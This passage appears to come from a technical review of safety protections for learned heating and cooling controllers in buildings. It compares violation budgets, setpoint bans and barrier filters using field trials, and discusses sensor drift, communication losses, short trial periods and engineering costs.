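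The user chooses how many Kelvin-hours below the temperature limit to allow in each 15-minute step. The controller keeps a running total, adding the allowance and subtracting the violation it measures. When the total is zero or negative, the controller plans to stay above the limit by a margin that covers 98% of the model's past errors. With the published settings, each unused Kelvin-hour lowers the planned minimum temperature by 1 K, until it is 0.5 K below the limit.

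With a margin of 0.3 K and the trial's smallest budget, 1.44 Kelvin-hours a day, the controller would reach the full relaxation once it had saved 0.8 Kelvin-hours. That takes about 13 hours without a violation.

Shi and Jones tested three budgets for six days each and compared them with the heat pump's standard mode. The table shows their figures converted to daily totals.

| Controller | Dates in 2026 | Budget (Kelvin-hours a day) | Measured (Kelvin-hours a day) | Average outdoor temperature | Heat used (kWh a day) |
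|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mode | 20–26 February | – | 0.2 | 8.1 °C | 97 |
| Small budget | 22–28 March | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 °C | 84 |
| Medium budget | 11–17 May | 2.9 | 2.7 | 9.7 °C | 63 |
| Large budget | 13–19 April | 4.8 | 2.7 | 12.6 °C | 27 |

The two smaller budgets worked as intended. The house used only part of the largest budget because the weather was mild, and heating fell almost to zero in the last three days. During the medium-budget run, someone opened a window and the temperature dropped. This drop counted against the budget like any other violation, and the run still finished within its budget. A barrier filter would have needed a margin set in advance for the open window, as in the one-room example.

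The residents' feedback helped define a violation. It set the mix of air and floor temperature that the controller measured, and it lowered the minimum from 21.5 °C to as little as 19.5 °C in strong sunshine. Only temperatures below the minimum counted as violations, so the record would not show overheating. These choices suit the household, but the violation totals cannot be compared with those from other houses.

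The controller adjusted the heating water temperature every minute, in limited steps, and left the heat pump's internal controls in place. Shi and Jones do not describe a separate override for the residents.

### Faults that simulations leave out

Sensors in working plants drift. At one Trane site, a chiller's own sensor read about 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the sensor in the main chilled-water pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The learned controller learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which met the limit only while the sensor error stayed the same. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would put the main pipe about 2 °F over its limit until the controller learned the new relationship. Luo and colleagues saw sensor readings jump after a recalibration, and they also found stuck sensors and limits written in the wrong units.

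In the Indiana house, the controllers used a temperature sensor in the return air duct, while the thermostat used a sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than the controllers had planned. The RL trial lost about seven days to five interruptions caused by communication failures. Lost commands are especially harmful when a controller is still learning, because the controller may record an action that never happened and learn from the false result. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data.

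The RL controller's thermal model also became physically wrong when its estimate of solar heating turned negative, as if sunshine cooled the house. The 17 °C ban did not depend on that model. A barrier filter using the model would have required too much heat on sunny days near the lower comfort limit and allowed too much near the upper one.

People who run buildings may never have written their limits down precisely. At the Trane sites, some combinations of limits left the learned controller with no permitted action, and in other cases the rule-based controller took actions that the learned one was forbidden to take. Engineers had to work out which limits were necessary. The same problem would arise with a barrier filter.

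### Rare events and unmatched weather

Field trials are usually too short to include the events a safety layer is meant to handle. A month-long trial in one house may include one severe cold spell, and a six-day trial may include none. The Trane trials took place as the seasons changed, and the learned controller saved less energy when the weather was hot and demand was high. A plant also has the least spare capacity to correct a mistake under those conditions.

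Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a fair comparison of controllers needs the same plant and the same disturbances. Alternating controllers from day to day, as Luo and colleagues did, comes closest to this. Luo and colleagues also left out the two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. In the Indiana house, the ordinary control and MPC data came from the winter of 2022–23 and the RL data from early 2025. Mulayim and colleagues corrected for outdoor temperature, but any other change in the house over those two years would be mistaken for an effect of the controller.

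The Swiss runs took place in different weeks between February and May, so Shi and Jones make no claim about energy savings from them. In simulation, they repeated the same two winter weeks 20 times with different sensor noise and forecast errors. With a violation budget of 0.02 Kelvin-hours per step, the average violation was 0.0198 and barely varied between runs. Three field runs are too few to show whether violations would be as consistent in a real building.

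A safety layer's contribution is hard to measure in a real building. Luo and colleagues did not test their safeguards one at a time because each version would have needed a long run in varied weather. In a simulator, researchers can remove the filter and rerun the same year, as in the STEMS study.

### Simple limits compared with barrier filters

Most of the protections used in these trials have a close relative among the filters in the research literature.

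| Protection in the field | Similar method in research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on setpoints below 17 °C | A thermostat as a proven backup controller | Nobody has proved that the thermostat can hold the limit in extreme cold |
| Limits on predicted sensor readings | Barrier condition with gamma = 1 and an uncertainty margin | The margin is the disagreement between networks, not a bound on their error |
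| Automatic return to conventional rules | Switching to a baseline with a barrier certificate | The switch happens after a violation, or when no action is permitted, instead of before a violation |
| Kelvin-hour budget | A cumulative constraint | It limits the total but not the size of any single violation |

Unlike a filter, a person can respond to discomfort that no sensor measures, as the complaints at 18 °C show. But a person has to notice the problem first and may be asleep or away, so human override works better for discomfort that builds slowly than for an overloaded cable.

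In a room that heats quickly, a simple setpoint limit can provide much of the protection that a filter does. If the engineer sets the lowest permitted setpoint at 20 °C instead of 17 °C, the thermostat turns on the heating when the room cools to the comfort limit, much as a filter with gamma = 1 does. Neither is enough for severe cold spells or floor heating, where a predictive filter or a barrier based on a backup run works better. A filter can also share limited power between devices, which a setpoint limit cannot.

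That advantage requires engineering time. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that moving their MPC to another house would take about nine engineer-days, five of them for the model and control settings. They estimate that one engineer-day costs over $1,000, equal to several years of energy savings in a typical home. A barrier filter also needs a thermal model, so the cost would be easier to justify in a large building, or in one where slow heating or a shared power limit makes simple bans inadequate.

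Two tests on real equipment used versions of these filters, but neither concerned room temperature. Garg and colleagues used a barrier function to limit pressure in a vehicle's heat pump. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* applied a projection layer to a home's battery and car charger to enforce a grid limit.

An engineer could test a barrier filter for room temperature at little risk by running it alongside a building's existing controls and recording its corrections without applying them. Over a winter, the log would show how far the filter's predictions were from the measured temperatures and how often it found no permitted action. Learning how the rooms and occupants respond to the corrections would require letting the filter act, with the ordinary thermostat ready to take over.
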